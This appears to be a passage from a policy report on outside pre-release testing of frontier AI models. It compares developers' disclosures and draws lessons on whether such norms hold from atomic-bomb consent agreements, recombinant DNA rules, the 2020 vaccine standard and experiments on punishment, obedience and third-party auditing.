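Outside testing did not decline along with those promises, which concern what a company does about a dangerous model. The experts credited Meta with more outside evaluations than before, even as it retreated on pausing. Such a company gives outsiders more access but makes their findings less likely to stop a release, and a count of outside tests alone would show this as progress.

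### Outside tests of nine leading models

For its index, the Future of Life Institute also compiled what each developer had disclosed, mostly in system cards and survey answers, about outside testing of one leading model. Most of the models came out in 2026, though xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 dates from November 2025.

| Model | Outside testers before release | Longest continuous access | Kind of access | Publication of results |
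|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | UK AISI | Not stated | Pre-release versions, including the model's full written reasoning | Testers may publish after Anthropic's review |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | CAISI, UK AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | Two to three weeks | Versions without training to refuse harmful requests | Pre-release results need OpenAI's approval |
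| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Two to three weeks | Versions with the relevant safety filters off | Google published its own summary |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI, SecureBio and four others | Not stated | Versions without training to refuse harmful requests | Testers' freedom to publish not stated |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
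| DeepSeek V4 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | None commissioned | None | None | None |
| Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Mistral Large 3 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Developers reported outside testing for four of the nine models, denied it for one, and said nothing about the other four. If silence counts as a breach, the compliance rate is 44 percent. Leaving out the four undisclosed cases raises it to 80 percent, and if outsiders tested all four without any public disclosure, it would be 89 percent.

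All four developers that reported outside testing are large American companies. The norm seems strongest among them, or at least they see the most value in saying they follow it. It is too early to say that DeepSeek or Alibaba broke the norm, because American and British testers may not have expected either company to approach them.

California's SB 53 is also changing what it means when a developer doesn't mention outside evaluators. Grok 4.1 came out before the law took effect, but a covered developer that now omits their role may be breaking the law. It could still comply by reporting that no outsider took part.

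Counting only one leading model per company probably makes outside testing look more common than it is. Suppose a company releases ten models in a year and invites outsiders to test only the most prominent one. Researchers who looked only at that model would record full compliance, even though the company invited outside testing for just 10 percent of its releases.

Among government testers, the Future of Life Institute lists UK AISI for two models and CAISI for only one, although CAISI had agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI told the institute that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, including for some of the testing by CAISI and UK AISI. CAISI's absence from the entry for Claude Opus 4.7 is therefore weak evidence that it did not test the model. The same is true of Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which the institute names no government tester.

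The timing of the tests is more informative. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after the company had been using the model widely for some time. Meta reported that outside tests of Muse Spark ended before broad internal use. The institute's summary calls OpenAI the only company to have disclosed the timing, but its comparison includes Meta's answer. Meta's order is better if the worst risks arise during internal use, though the outsiders who tested GPT-5.5 could still have influenced its public release.

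Outsiders may also test a version that the public never uses. OpenAI gave its testers early versions and final launch candidates. Google modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of tests under its safety framework, though it described the changes. Small changes may not matter, but readers need to know which version the outsiders tested before they rely on a result.

The experts also considered payment by developers a limit on testers' independence at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both companies told the Future of Life Institute that payment never depends on the results, and OpenAI said it had no financial ties to CAISI, UK AISI or METR. That addresses the concern that a developer could buy a particular result, but a commercial tester may still want the developer to hire it again.

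The institute did not track whether outside tests changed a release. Meta decided that Muse Spark could pose a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and added safeguards it judged sufficient. But the published comparison does not connect that decision to any outsider's finding.

The evidence for the index also ended three weeks before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6. A checklist that recorded only whether outsiders had tested the model would have scored GPT-5.6, whose general release was delayed, the same as a model that launched on schedule.

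### Why a clean record proves little

Even a complete list of outside tests would not show how a company responds when a tester objects. None of the four developers in the table that reported outside tests said that a tester had asked it not to launch.

A company can keep a clean record for years without intending to obey outside testers. Suppose testers object to one release in 20 and the company would override half of all objections. The chance that it overrides an objection at any given release is then 2.5 percent, and the chance that it has never done so after ten releases is about 78 percent.

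If we start by assuming that a company is equally likely to be this kind or one that would always obey, ten releases without an override raise the probability that it would always obey only from 50 to 56 percent. The record is even less informative if testers need the developer's permission to publish, because the developer could then keep an override secret.

Researchers would therefore learn more from counting objections than from counting tests. For each release, they would need to know when the testers got access, when the company set its launch date, what the testers asked for and what the company did about it.

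## Earlier technologies: nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and vaccines

Outside review of frontier AI is only a few years old, so nobody yet knows how it would fare over decades or under a series of presidents. Some older technologies have longer records. The United States once promised not to use an atomic bomb without Britain's consent. American biologists later agreed to let a committee review some genetic experiments. In 2020 the US drug regulator asked vaccine makers for more safety data than the White House wanted to wait for.

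### How Britain lost its veto over the atomic bomb

In 1943, President Franklin Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, signed the *Quebec Agreement*, which pooled their countries' secret work on an atomic bomb. The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else "without each other's consent". This formally gave Britain a veto, but the agreement set no penalty for a country that went ahead alone. It also set up a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian to settle disputes about its meaning.

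Britain gave its consent less than two years later, with little discussion. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) traces the steps. On April 30, 1945, Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, who represented Britain on the committee, told London that the Americans would soon need an answer. Churchill and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, discussed what form the consent should take. Churchill initialled the text on July 1, and Wilson delivered it on July 4. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records the consent without any reasons or conditions. The consent covered every possible target in Japan, and Britain gave it twelve days before the first test explosion, before anyone could be sure the bomb would work.

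Historians disagree about why Britain gave its approval so easily. Britain's official historians, John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, thought that the country was too weak to do more than approve what the Americans wanted, and that it hoped to earn atomic cooperation after the war by causing no trouble. Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein put more weight on Churchill's wish to have the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union.

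Hymans objects that both accounts treat Britain as a single actor. Churchill refused to tell the full cabinet or the chiefs of staff about the project. When Anderson asked him to tell more people, he wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin. Yet Anderson and Churchill's science adviser both had reservations about using the bomb without more diplomacy first. So did Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, who went to the American war secretary on his own initiative to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning.

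These explanations are compatible, since weakness may explain why Britain didn't refuse, and Churchill's secrecy explains why so few people could consider refusing. A second party's consent adds little scrutiny if one person gives it and has kept others from advising him.

Still, the Americans asked for Britain's approval and acted as if they were obliged to, which is roughly what Perry and Tucker mean by accepting a rule. Nobody knows what the Americans would have done if Churchill had said no.

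### Uranium, aid and the end of the clause

The United States and Britain fell out over atomic cooperation soon after the war. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department adviser Arneson, gives the American account. In November 1945 President Harry Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill in July, believed this entitled Britain to American help with its own atomic programme. Truman answered that the phrase covered only basic science and did not oblige him to supply plans for a plutonium plant. Congress then restricted the sharing of atomic information in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

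However, Britain had uranium that the Americans wanted. Under a temporary arrangement from July 1946, the two countries divided new uranium ore equally. Britain accumulated far more than it could use, while the American bomb programme ran short.

Members of Congress objected to the consent clause when they learned about it. Forrestal, then defence secretary, recorded a November 1947 meeting about it in *Memorandum of Conversation*. Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, told two senators that Britain had wanted the clause partly because it feared reprisals if the Americans used the bomb in Europe. Lovett's first aim in the coming talks was to scrap the clause. One of the senators, Arthur Vandenberg, said he would have to propose conditions on long-term American aid to Britain if Lovett failed.

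Few people could have noticed the clause end on January 7, 1948, when the American, British and Canadian members of the Combined Policy Committee adopted a *modus vivendi*, or working arrangement, as a minute of one of their meetings. The National Security Council's *Staff Study* (1952) quotes its main provision, which declared earlier atomic agreements among the three governments "null and of no effect". There were some exceptions, but none concerned the use of the bomb, and the new arrangement did not mention that subject. Britain's veto therefore ended with the other parts of the Quebec Agreement that were not kept.

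According to a draft of his remarks, *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948), Lovett explained the advantages of a modus vivendi to a congressional committee. It was informal enough not to need the Senate's approval, but it still made clear what the three governments intended. He described the old clause as appearing to bind the United States to "consult" Britain, although the text required Britain's consent. This description understated what Britain was giving up.

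Lovett's report suggests several reasons why Britain accepted:

- Britain wanted technical information, and the arrangement allowed exchanges on agreed topics. Arneson counts nine of them, though the Americans shared less than Britain hoped.
- The British negotiators arrived with instructions not to give up any of their uranium stockpile. Lovett's side told them that no Western country could feel secure if American bomb production suffered. They went home to consult their superiors and returned ready to agree.
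- Britain needed American money. Lovett did not say that anyone had used Vandenberg's threat against the British, but they could hardly have overlooked how much they depended on American aid.

The first two reasons have better support than the third, because Lovett described the negotiations directly. But he was reporting a success to the politicians who had demanded it, and he had no reason to dwell on any threats. In any case, Britain gave up its veto as part of a larger bargain with a country it relied on for defence, not because it had come to think the veto unnecessary.

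### Truman's word

Within six months, Britain had gained new leverage over American bombing plans. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the United States sent 60 long-range bombers to British airfields, and another group followed in August. The two air forces arranged the visit informally, without agreeing how long the aircraft would stay or who would decide on their use, and it became permanent. In a war, the Americans would want those airfields, which would also make Britain an obvious target.

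On November 30, 1950, after Chinese troops had entered the Korean War, President Truman's answers at a press conference left the impression that he was considering using the atomic bomb. British Prime Minister Clement Attlee travelled to Washington a few days later. An American position paper for the talks advised against any commitment that would restrict American action.

*Memorandum for the Record* (Jessup and Arneson, 1950) describes a promise Truman made to Attlee on December 7 that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not make it any better, and Attlee thanked him.

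Truman's advisers weakened the promise the next day. During a break in the talks, Lovett reminded Truman how much trouble the Quebec clause had caused with Congress. Arneson drafted two sentences for the public statement, which Truman approved and the British accepted. In the text reproduced by the Truman Library (1950), Truman hoped that he would never have to use the bomb and told Attlee of his "desire to keep the Prime Minister at all times informed" of developments that might change the situation. Strictly speaking, this did not commit him to inform Attlee, let alone consult him.

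The two governments then argued over the minutes. British officials had recorded Truman's first statement, and the Americans wanted them to delete it, saying that his correction had changed the record of the conference. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own files, so the two governments had different records of the promise, neither of them public.

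People outside the talks could tell that something was unclear. While Attlee was still in Washington, an MP asked for an assurance that Britain had a right to be consulted, since it had held one in 1943. The minister replied that Attlee believed there should be prior consultation, which was not the same as a right to it (Hansard, 1950). On December 12 Churchill, now leader of the opposition, complained that Attlee had added little to the published statement (Hansard, 1950). Papers Past's *Use of Atom Bomb*, a New Zealand newspaper report, describes similar complaints in the London press. Attlee asked the House to accept his assurance that the two governments had no differences on the matter. Time's *Agreeing to Disagree* interpreted the outcome as a promise to notify Britain and called it a partial victory for Attlee.

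University of Toronto Libraries' *Truman-Attlee Discussions*, an introduction to a Canadian government file, describes a deliberate blurring of "inform" and "consult". The ambiguity was useful to both governments because Attlee could tell his party that he had won a concession, while Truman could tell Congress that he hadn't made one. But if Truman had later sent Attlee a telegram only an hour before an attack, no one could have shown that he had broken the published agreement.

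Secrecy also protected the weaker wording, because most of the public had never seen the Quebec Agreement and could not compare the new terms with the old ones. Jones (2011), in *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation*, notes that Attlee and Churchill corresponded on the subject in early 1951 and that British and American officials worked closely on the replies to Churchill. Jones thinks this is probably why Churchill left the agreement out of the fifth volume of his war memoirs.

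### What Britain kept

By January 1952 Churchill was prime minister again, and he obtained a firmer but narrower promise. The communiqué reproduced by the Truman Library (1952) made the emergency use of American bases in Britain "a matter for joint decision" by the two governments "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". It did not cover bombers that took off from anywhere else or mention atomic weapons, and governments could disagree about what circumstances would leave time for a joint decision. Within those limits, Britain was again supposed to help make the decision instead of only being told about it.

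American planners treated the two subjects differently. The National Security Council's study, completed that June, listed the people whose advice a president would want before using atomic weapons, all of them American officials. At the meeting where they gave that advice, they would also decide how far to consult other governments, "especially those whose consent is required before their bases can be used".

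The distinction became clearer after President Dwight Eisenhower took office. In March 1953 the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, asked the new secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, to renew both promises. The State Department's *Use of United Kingdom Bases and Consultation with the United Kingdom* (1953) records that Dulles agreed to the wording on bases almost at once but would not commit Eisenhower to consulting Britain about the bomb. Arneson told the meeting that any private assurance from Truman had been personal and had never bound the government. Eden accepted this and said Britain wanted only a private assurance from Eisenhower to Churchill, not a veto. Dulles replied that only Eisenhower could make such a promise and that it would bind nobody else.

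Truman's promise was a personal undertaking and ended with his presidency. The wording on bases passed from one government to the next, and a British minister was still quoting it to Parliament in 1986 (Hansard, 1986). But it had not become any stronger. When an MP asked in 1957 whether it governed the decision to put American bombers in Britain on fifteen-minute alert, the prime minister answered that it concerned the use of the bases, not the readiness of the forces there (Hansard, 1957).

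The most likely explanation is that Britain controlled the airfields. Once the Americans had their own bombs and enough uranium, they could use the weapon without British agreement, but they could not easily fly from British bases if the British government objected. Jones adds that American leaders knew they would need allies in a general war, so British opinion could restrain them even without a formal veto. This makes the loss of the veto look less serious, but no president used an atomic bomb in these years, so the weaker arrangements were never tested.

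### Genetic engineering and a committee with no hold over companies

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing *recombinant DNA*. Some feared that they might create a dangerous microbe by accident. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University publicly asked other scientists to postpone the experiments that most worried the group. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to its likely danger, and that some experiments should wait.

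The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Universities set up local committees to check laboratories. NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, formed in 1974, advised on the rules and reviewed certain experiments before they began. The guidelines were not law, but they bound researchers because NIH made compliance a condition of funding and could withdraw it from those who broke them.

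A company that took no money from NIH could legally ignore the guidelines. Congress considered bills in 1977 that would have extended controls to private laboratories, but passed none. Companies nevertheless said they would comply, and from 1980 NIH ran a voluntary scheme that let them submit their plans to the committee while protecting trade secrets.

Fear of legislation probably explains part of why companies joined NIH's voluntary scheme, as it explains some of what AI developers do. It can't be the only reason, because the bills had stalled before the scheme began. Companies had other reasons to take part, since towns such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, had passed their own rules and NIH's approval could reassure neighbours and investors. How fully companies complied is less clear, because NIH had no power to inspect their laboratories and the record consists largely of what they chose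 to submit.

NIH loosened the guidelines within a few years, as experiments continued without the feared accidents. Researchers still followed the rules, and the committee responsible for them approved the changes, so this was not erosion in the sense used here. But many of the committee's members came from the same profession as the people it reviewed, and a critic could say they relaxed the rules because their colleagues found them tiresome. The lack of accidents supports the committee's decision, though the committee could not have known in 1976 that there would be none.

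In the best-known breach, Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), tried in July 1980 to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease by inserting genes into their bone marrow cells. He carried out the procedures in Israel and Italy without approval from UCLA's committee on human subjects or NIH. The treatment seems to have neither helped nor harmed the patients.

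The press reported the experiments that October. NIH investigated and concluded in 1981 that Cline had broken its rules on human subjects and on recombinant DNA. He lost research grants and resigned as head of his division at UCLA. NIH punished him for bypassing the reviewers, even though nobody had identified an injury.

Cline's punishment shows that a funder can enforce an informal rule against somebody who needs its money. It is much weaker evidence about companies, because NIH could not have done the same to a scientist whose salary and laboratory came from investors. NIH was also unable to prevent the breach, since Cline treated both patients abroad and the case came to light only afterward.

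The first NIH-approved gene-therapy trial did not begin until 1990. Cline's punishment may have encouraged other researchers to wait, but the methods of the time were also poor, and scientists had little to gain from copying an experiment that had not worked. The delay is therefore weak evidence that the punishment deterred anyone.

### The vaccine standard of 2020

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has much more power than NIH's committee had, because a manufacturer cannot lawfully sell a new vaccine without the FDA's permission. In an emergency, the agency can authorise a vaccine early if it's reasonable to believe that the vaccine may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The law does not say how long manufacturers must follow the volunteers in a trial, and the FDA's informal rule in autumn 2020 concerned the length of this follow-up.

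The agency wanted a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, meaning that at least half of the volunteers had been followed for that long. FDA officials chose this period because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks.

Pfizer, which was ahead of its competitors, had begun its main trial in late July and gave its two doses three weeks apart. It could not meet the standard until the third week of November, after the presidential election on November 3. President Trump had repeatedly suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the election.

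On September 8 the chief executives of nine manufacturers publicly pledged to seek approval or emergency authorisation only after a large trial, designed to meet the requirements of regulators such as the FDA, had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. The companies were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi. The pledge did not mention two months of follow-up, but it made an early release harder for the White House to achieve, because the government had nothing to authorise until a manufacturer applied.

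The FDA sent its guidance to the White House for clearance later that month. On September 23 Trump said the White House might or might not approve it, and that it sounded political. *The New York Times* reported on October 5 that senior officials were blocking it because of the two-month requirement. The next day the FDA included the standard in the public briefing papers for a meeting of its outside vaccine advisers. The White House cleared the guidance within hours. Trump complained on Twitter that the new rules would make it harder to speed up vaccines before the election.

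The FDA's move worked because manufacturers mainly needed to know what the agency would expect, and they could learn that from any document that set out the standard. Once the standard was public, the White House could gain little by holding back the formal version. It could still have overruled the agency, because the statute gives the power to authorise a product to the health secretary, who had delegated it to the FDA but answered to Trump. The expectation that politicians would leave the decision to the agency's scientists was therefore also partly informal. An authorisation against the scientists' advice would have been obvious to the public, and doctors and patients might have refused the vaccine.

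Pfizer announced strong results on November 9 and applied for authorisation on November 20 with the follow-up data the FDA had asked for. The outside advisers backed the vaccine on December 10 by 17 votes to 4, with one abstention. On December 11 *The Washington Post* reported that Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, had told the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to be ready to resign if the agency did not authorise the vaccine that day. Hahn called the account untrue and said Meadows had encouraged him to keep working quickly. The FDA authorised the vaccine that evening.

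Even if the report was accurate, the threat came after Pfizer had met the standard and the advisers had voted, and it may have sped up the decision by a few hours. The dispute in September and October was a much harder test, because the White House was trying to change what the agency would require. The FDA kept its standard even though the pressure came from its own superior, a condition in which the theory predicted that a norm would be among its weakest.

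### Comparing the cases

| | Atomic bomb, 1943–1953 | Recombinant DNA, 1976–1981 | Covid-19 vaccines, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Clear in 1943: any use against a third party. Vague after 1950, except for British bases | Detailed lists of experiments | A number: two months' median follow-up |
| Reviewer's independence | A separate government, but one that relied on American aid and protection | Scientists advising the agency that paid for the research | An agency under the president, with outside advisers |
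| Visibility of a breach | An attack would be obvious, but the promises behind it were secret or disputed | Low, especially in companies | High once the FDA had published the standard |
| Who could punish a breach | Britain, by withholding uranium, bases or support | NIH and universities, but only people who depended on them | The FDA by refusing permission; doctors and patients by refusing the vaccine |
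| Outcome | Consent lapsed; joint decision survived for bases | Companies said they complied; Cline broke the rules and lost funding | The standard held |

The vaccine standard did best on almost every row except independence, but the FDA also had legal power over the manufacturers. They would have needed its permission even if they had thought the two-month standard was pointless. The case therefore supports only a narrow claim, that publishing a precise standard can help a subordinate agency resist a president when the agency already has legal power over the companies. It does not show that a public number matters more than an independent reviewer.

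The atomic bomb is better evidence about how much independence protects a reviewer. Britain did not answer to the American president, yet it still lost its right to consent to the bomb's use and was left with only a vague hope of being informed. A reviewer that needs something from the party it reviews may be no freer than one that reports to that party. UK AISI is in a similar position with American developers.

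Three cases are too few to separate these influences. Even if each of the first four rows had only two possible values, there would be 16 combinations, and the table contains three. A historian could also explain the same outcomes by the personalities involved, the proximity of an election, or the Cold War.

The cases are also famous, so like the publicised disputes inside AI companies, they are a poor guide to how often such norms hold. Historians rarely write about committees that stopped meeting after a year. But the cases can still show what is possible, for example that an agency can outmanoeuvre a White House.

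Software also lacks some of the features that mattered most in the earlier cases. Using the atomic bomb required uranium and airfields, so Britain could bargain with things the Americans could not copy. An AI developer can release a model worldwide without a foreign government's land or materials. Cline depended on public grants, whereas the leading AI companies raise their money from investors and customers. A vaccine maker must by law wait for permission, while an American AI developer can release a model first and leave the government to find some other power to stop it, as the government did with export controls in June 2026.

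## Experiments and surveys on keeping and punishing norms

The theory predicts that a release norm will hold under certain conditions. Several experiments are relevant to those conditions, but they studied students, passers-by and factory auditors rather than AI developers.

### Punishment between equals

The theory predicted that a norm is safer when several parties can punish a breach. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested this with 112 students who played a game in groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens, chose how many to put into a common project, and kept the rest. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total, but the contributor ended up 0.6 worse off. If everyone contributed everything, each student earned 32 tokens. A student who kept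 everything while the other three contributed everything earned 44, and the others earned 24 each.

The students played ten rounds like this and ten more with a second stage, in which they saw what each group member had contributed and could pay to reduce someone's earnings. One punishment point cost one token and cut the target's earnings for that round by 10 percent, while ten points, the maximum, cost 30 tokens. Under standard economic theory, selfish players never pay to punish, so the second stage should have made no difference.

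| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Contributions rose as soon as students could punish each other and fell as soon as they no longer could. In the groups that stayed together, students who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points, which cost them about two-thirds of their earnings for the round.

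Visibility alone did not produce this effect. In two extra sessions run by Fehr and Gächter, students who saw each member's contribution but could not punish anyone contributed no more than students who saw only the group's total. Publishing the names of developers that skip reviews may therefore achieve little unless someone acts on the information.

*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) supports the general result. It repeated a 2006 experiment in which players chose in each round between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not, this time with 1,008 people at seven European laboratories. By the last round, most players at every laboratory had joined the group with sanctions, and they contributed more than the others. Five laboratories met all the criteria the team set in advance. In Oxford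 and Warsaw, players in the group with sanctions did not earn significantly more than those outside it.

People may therefore choose an arrangement that can punish them if it also restrains everyone else. This fits the White House accord, whose signatories accepted that its steps might later become law. But players in the replication could also reward each other, so it does not confirm the effect of punishment alone.

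People sometimes punish those who keep a norm. *Who punishes*, which compares behaviour across cities, finds that some low contributors punish players who contribute, though they punish other low contributors more often. Players in Fehr and Gächter's game never learned who had punished them, so they could not take revenge on a particular person, whereas a rival or a president can retaliate against a developer that criticises them publicly.

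### Bad examples spread

Contributions tend to fall over time when nobody can punish. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) traces the decline to people who are willing to contribute if others do but want to give somewhat less than the others. Contributions can therefore collapse without anyone intending it. Suppose one developer gives outside testers 28 days, and each later release by any developer allows 90 percent of the time the previous release did. After five more releases, testers would have less than 17 days, although each cut was small.

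Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2022), in *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance*, tested how people respond when they see others break a norm. They recruited 842 students at the University of Pennsylvania, each of whom chose a charity. In each of 20 rounds, the student and the charity both started with $10, and the student could give money to the charity, take some of its money or do neither. In separate surveys, people said that taking money was inappropriate, yet more than 40 percent of the students took some in the first round.

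The researchers then put the students into groups of two or four. Students who never saw the others' choices behaved much as they had in the first round. Those who saw them took about $2.20 more per round than they had at first. For every dollar that others had taken in the previous round, these students left their charity about 24 cents worse off. They did not respond when others gave.

In another version, students also learned whether the other members had correctly answered a question about Philadelphia's baseball team. They then followed good examples as well as bad ones, and the extra taking fell to about 75 cents a round. Even a trivial sign of having something in common seems to have helped. Bicchieri and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no version with a meaningless label, so the additional information itself might have had an effect.

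A watchdog that publishes a list of skipped reviews therefore risks showing rivals that skipping is common, if customers and officials do nothing about it. If they punish the companies on the list, it deters others. Naming the companies that complied may not offset the risk, since the students ignored good examples from people with no apparent connection to them. Developers that see themselves as members of one profession might respond better to such examples.

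Kees Keizer and colleagues studied how bad behaviour spreads in Groningen, in the Netherlands, in *The Spreading of Disorder* (2008). They attached flyers to bicycles parked in an alley with a sign prohibiting graffiti. When the alley wall was clean, 33 percent of the cyclists littered, compared with 69 percent when it had graffiti. In another experiment, they left an envelope with a visible €5 note sticking out of a mailbox. Thirteen percent of passers-by stole it when the mailbox was clean, compared with 27 percent when the mailbox had graffiti.

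In these experiments, signs that people had broken one rule made others more likely to break a different one. Several AI developers dropped their promises to pause, and by analogy, this could weaken their commitment to outside testing, even though that is a separate promise.

Jelte Wicherts and Marjan Bakker criticised the Groningen study's methods and statistics in 2014. In 2015, Marc Keuschnigg and Tobias Wolbring reported three field experiments in which disorder again led to further breaches, but only when little was at stake. Much is at stake in a major AI release, so the Groningen percentages are weak evidence of how developers would behave. They may be more relevant to minor updates, where skipping a review saves a few days and hardly anyone notices.

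### Orders from above

Executive pressure works partly through employees who carry out decisions they dislike. The psychologist Stanley Milgram studied such obedience at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told volunteers to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks for each mistake he made in a memory test. The man was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

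Milgram then varied the situation. In one version, two accomplices worked alongside the volunteer, and one refused to continue at 150 volts and the other at 210. Only 4 of 40 volunteers continued to the end. In another version, two experimenters disagreed at 150 volts about whether to go on. None of the 20 volunteers continued to the end, and almost all stopped as soon as the disagreement began. But when someone else gave the shocks and the volunteer only helped with the test, 37 of 40 stayed until the end.

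If employees behave like these volunteers, a chief executive will find it harder to override a safety review after a few senior people have openly refused to comply. A visible disagreement between two leaders might be enough to have this effect. However, most employees do supporting work and never make the launch decision, and Milgram's volunteers were most obedient when they were in that position.

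Milgram's methods have serious problems. The psychologist Diana Baumrind objected in 1964 to the distress he caused his volunteers. Gina Perry later examined his archive and found that the experimenter often departed from the script to press people to continue, and that many volunteers doubted the shocks were real. In a 2020 analysis, Perry and colleagues found that those who believed in the shocks were more likely to stop. The 65 percent obedience rate therefore probably overstates how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger on command.

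The effect of seeing peers refuse is also less certain than Milgram's figures suggest. Jerry Burger repeated part of the work in *Replicating Milgram* (2009), but for ethical reasons he stopped everyone at the 150-volt stage. In the basic version, 28 of 40 people (70 percent) were ready to go further. When participants first saw someone else refuse at 90 volts, 19 of 30 (63 percent) were still ready to continue. That difference is small enough to be chance. Burger used one refuser rather than two, and his early cutoff hid any effect at higher voltages, so he did not disprove Milgram's result. But his findings are a reason not to rely on a single resignation to stop a launch.

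### The auditors of Gujarat

The closest experimental evidence on outside review comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Under the original rules, the plant chose and paid the auditor.

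Under these rules, an auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence over a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000 (roughly $800). At that price, auditors could not have been taking all the measurements. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), manufacturers went to court to end the scheme, complaining that the board never acted on the reports. In 2010 the Gujarat High Court kept the audits and ordered the board to act on them.

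Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a trial they ran with the board in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
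- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew this could happen but not where.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

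Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of those plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent of the colleges' readings were above it. The auditors had placed 73 percent of the plants between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, while the colleges found only 19 percent in that range. Auditors who made up a figure apparently chose one just below the limit because it looked less suspicious than a very low one.

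Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 percent, to roughly one reading in 20.

Some audit firms, 15 of them in the second year, worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at clients who had hired them directly, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. The firms already knew how to measure pollution, but they did so more honestly when the client could not choose, pay or replace them and when somebody might check their work.

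The researchers also found that, about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28 percent. The size of the reduction depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They preferred the uncapped figure because those plants had long records of breaking the rules. That is reasonable, but the smaller figures are a fair lower estimate.

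Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. When a plant exceeded a limit by more than ten times, over 70 percent of the board's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities, compared with below 10 percent for plants only slightly over the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour where a plant could expect to be punished for a bad one. By the same reasoning, an honest report on an AI model may not change a release if the developer can ignore it without penalty.

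The trial cannot show which of the four changes caused the results, because the plants in the new system received all four together. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus mattered, since the pollution auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without random assignment, an auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency, and without rechecks, higher pay would not stop a plant from offering a bribe.

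In each year of the trial, roughly three in ten plants submitted no audit, and the share did not differ significantly between the two systems. Some of these plants were probably exempt or had closed, but others chose to risk a penalty. Giving auditors better incentives does not make an unwilling plant submit an audit, and it would not make an unwilling developer submit its model.

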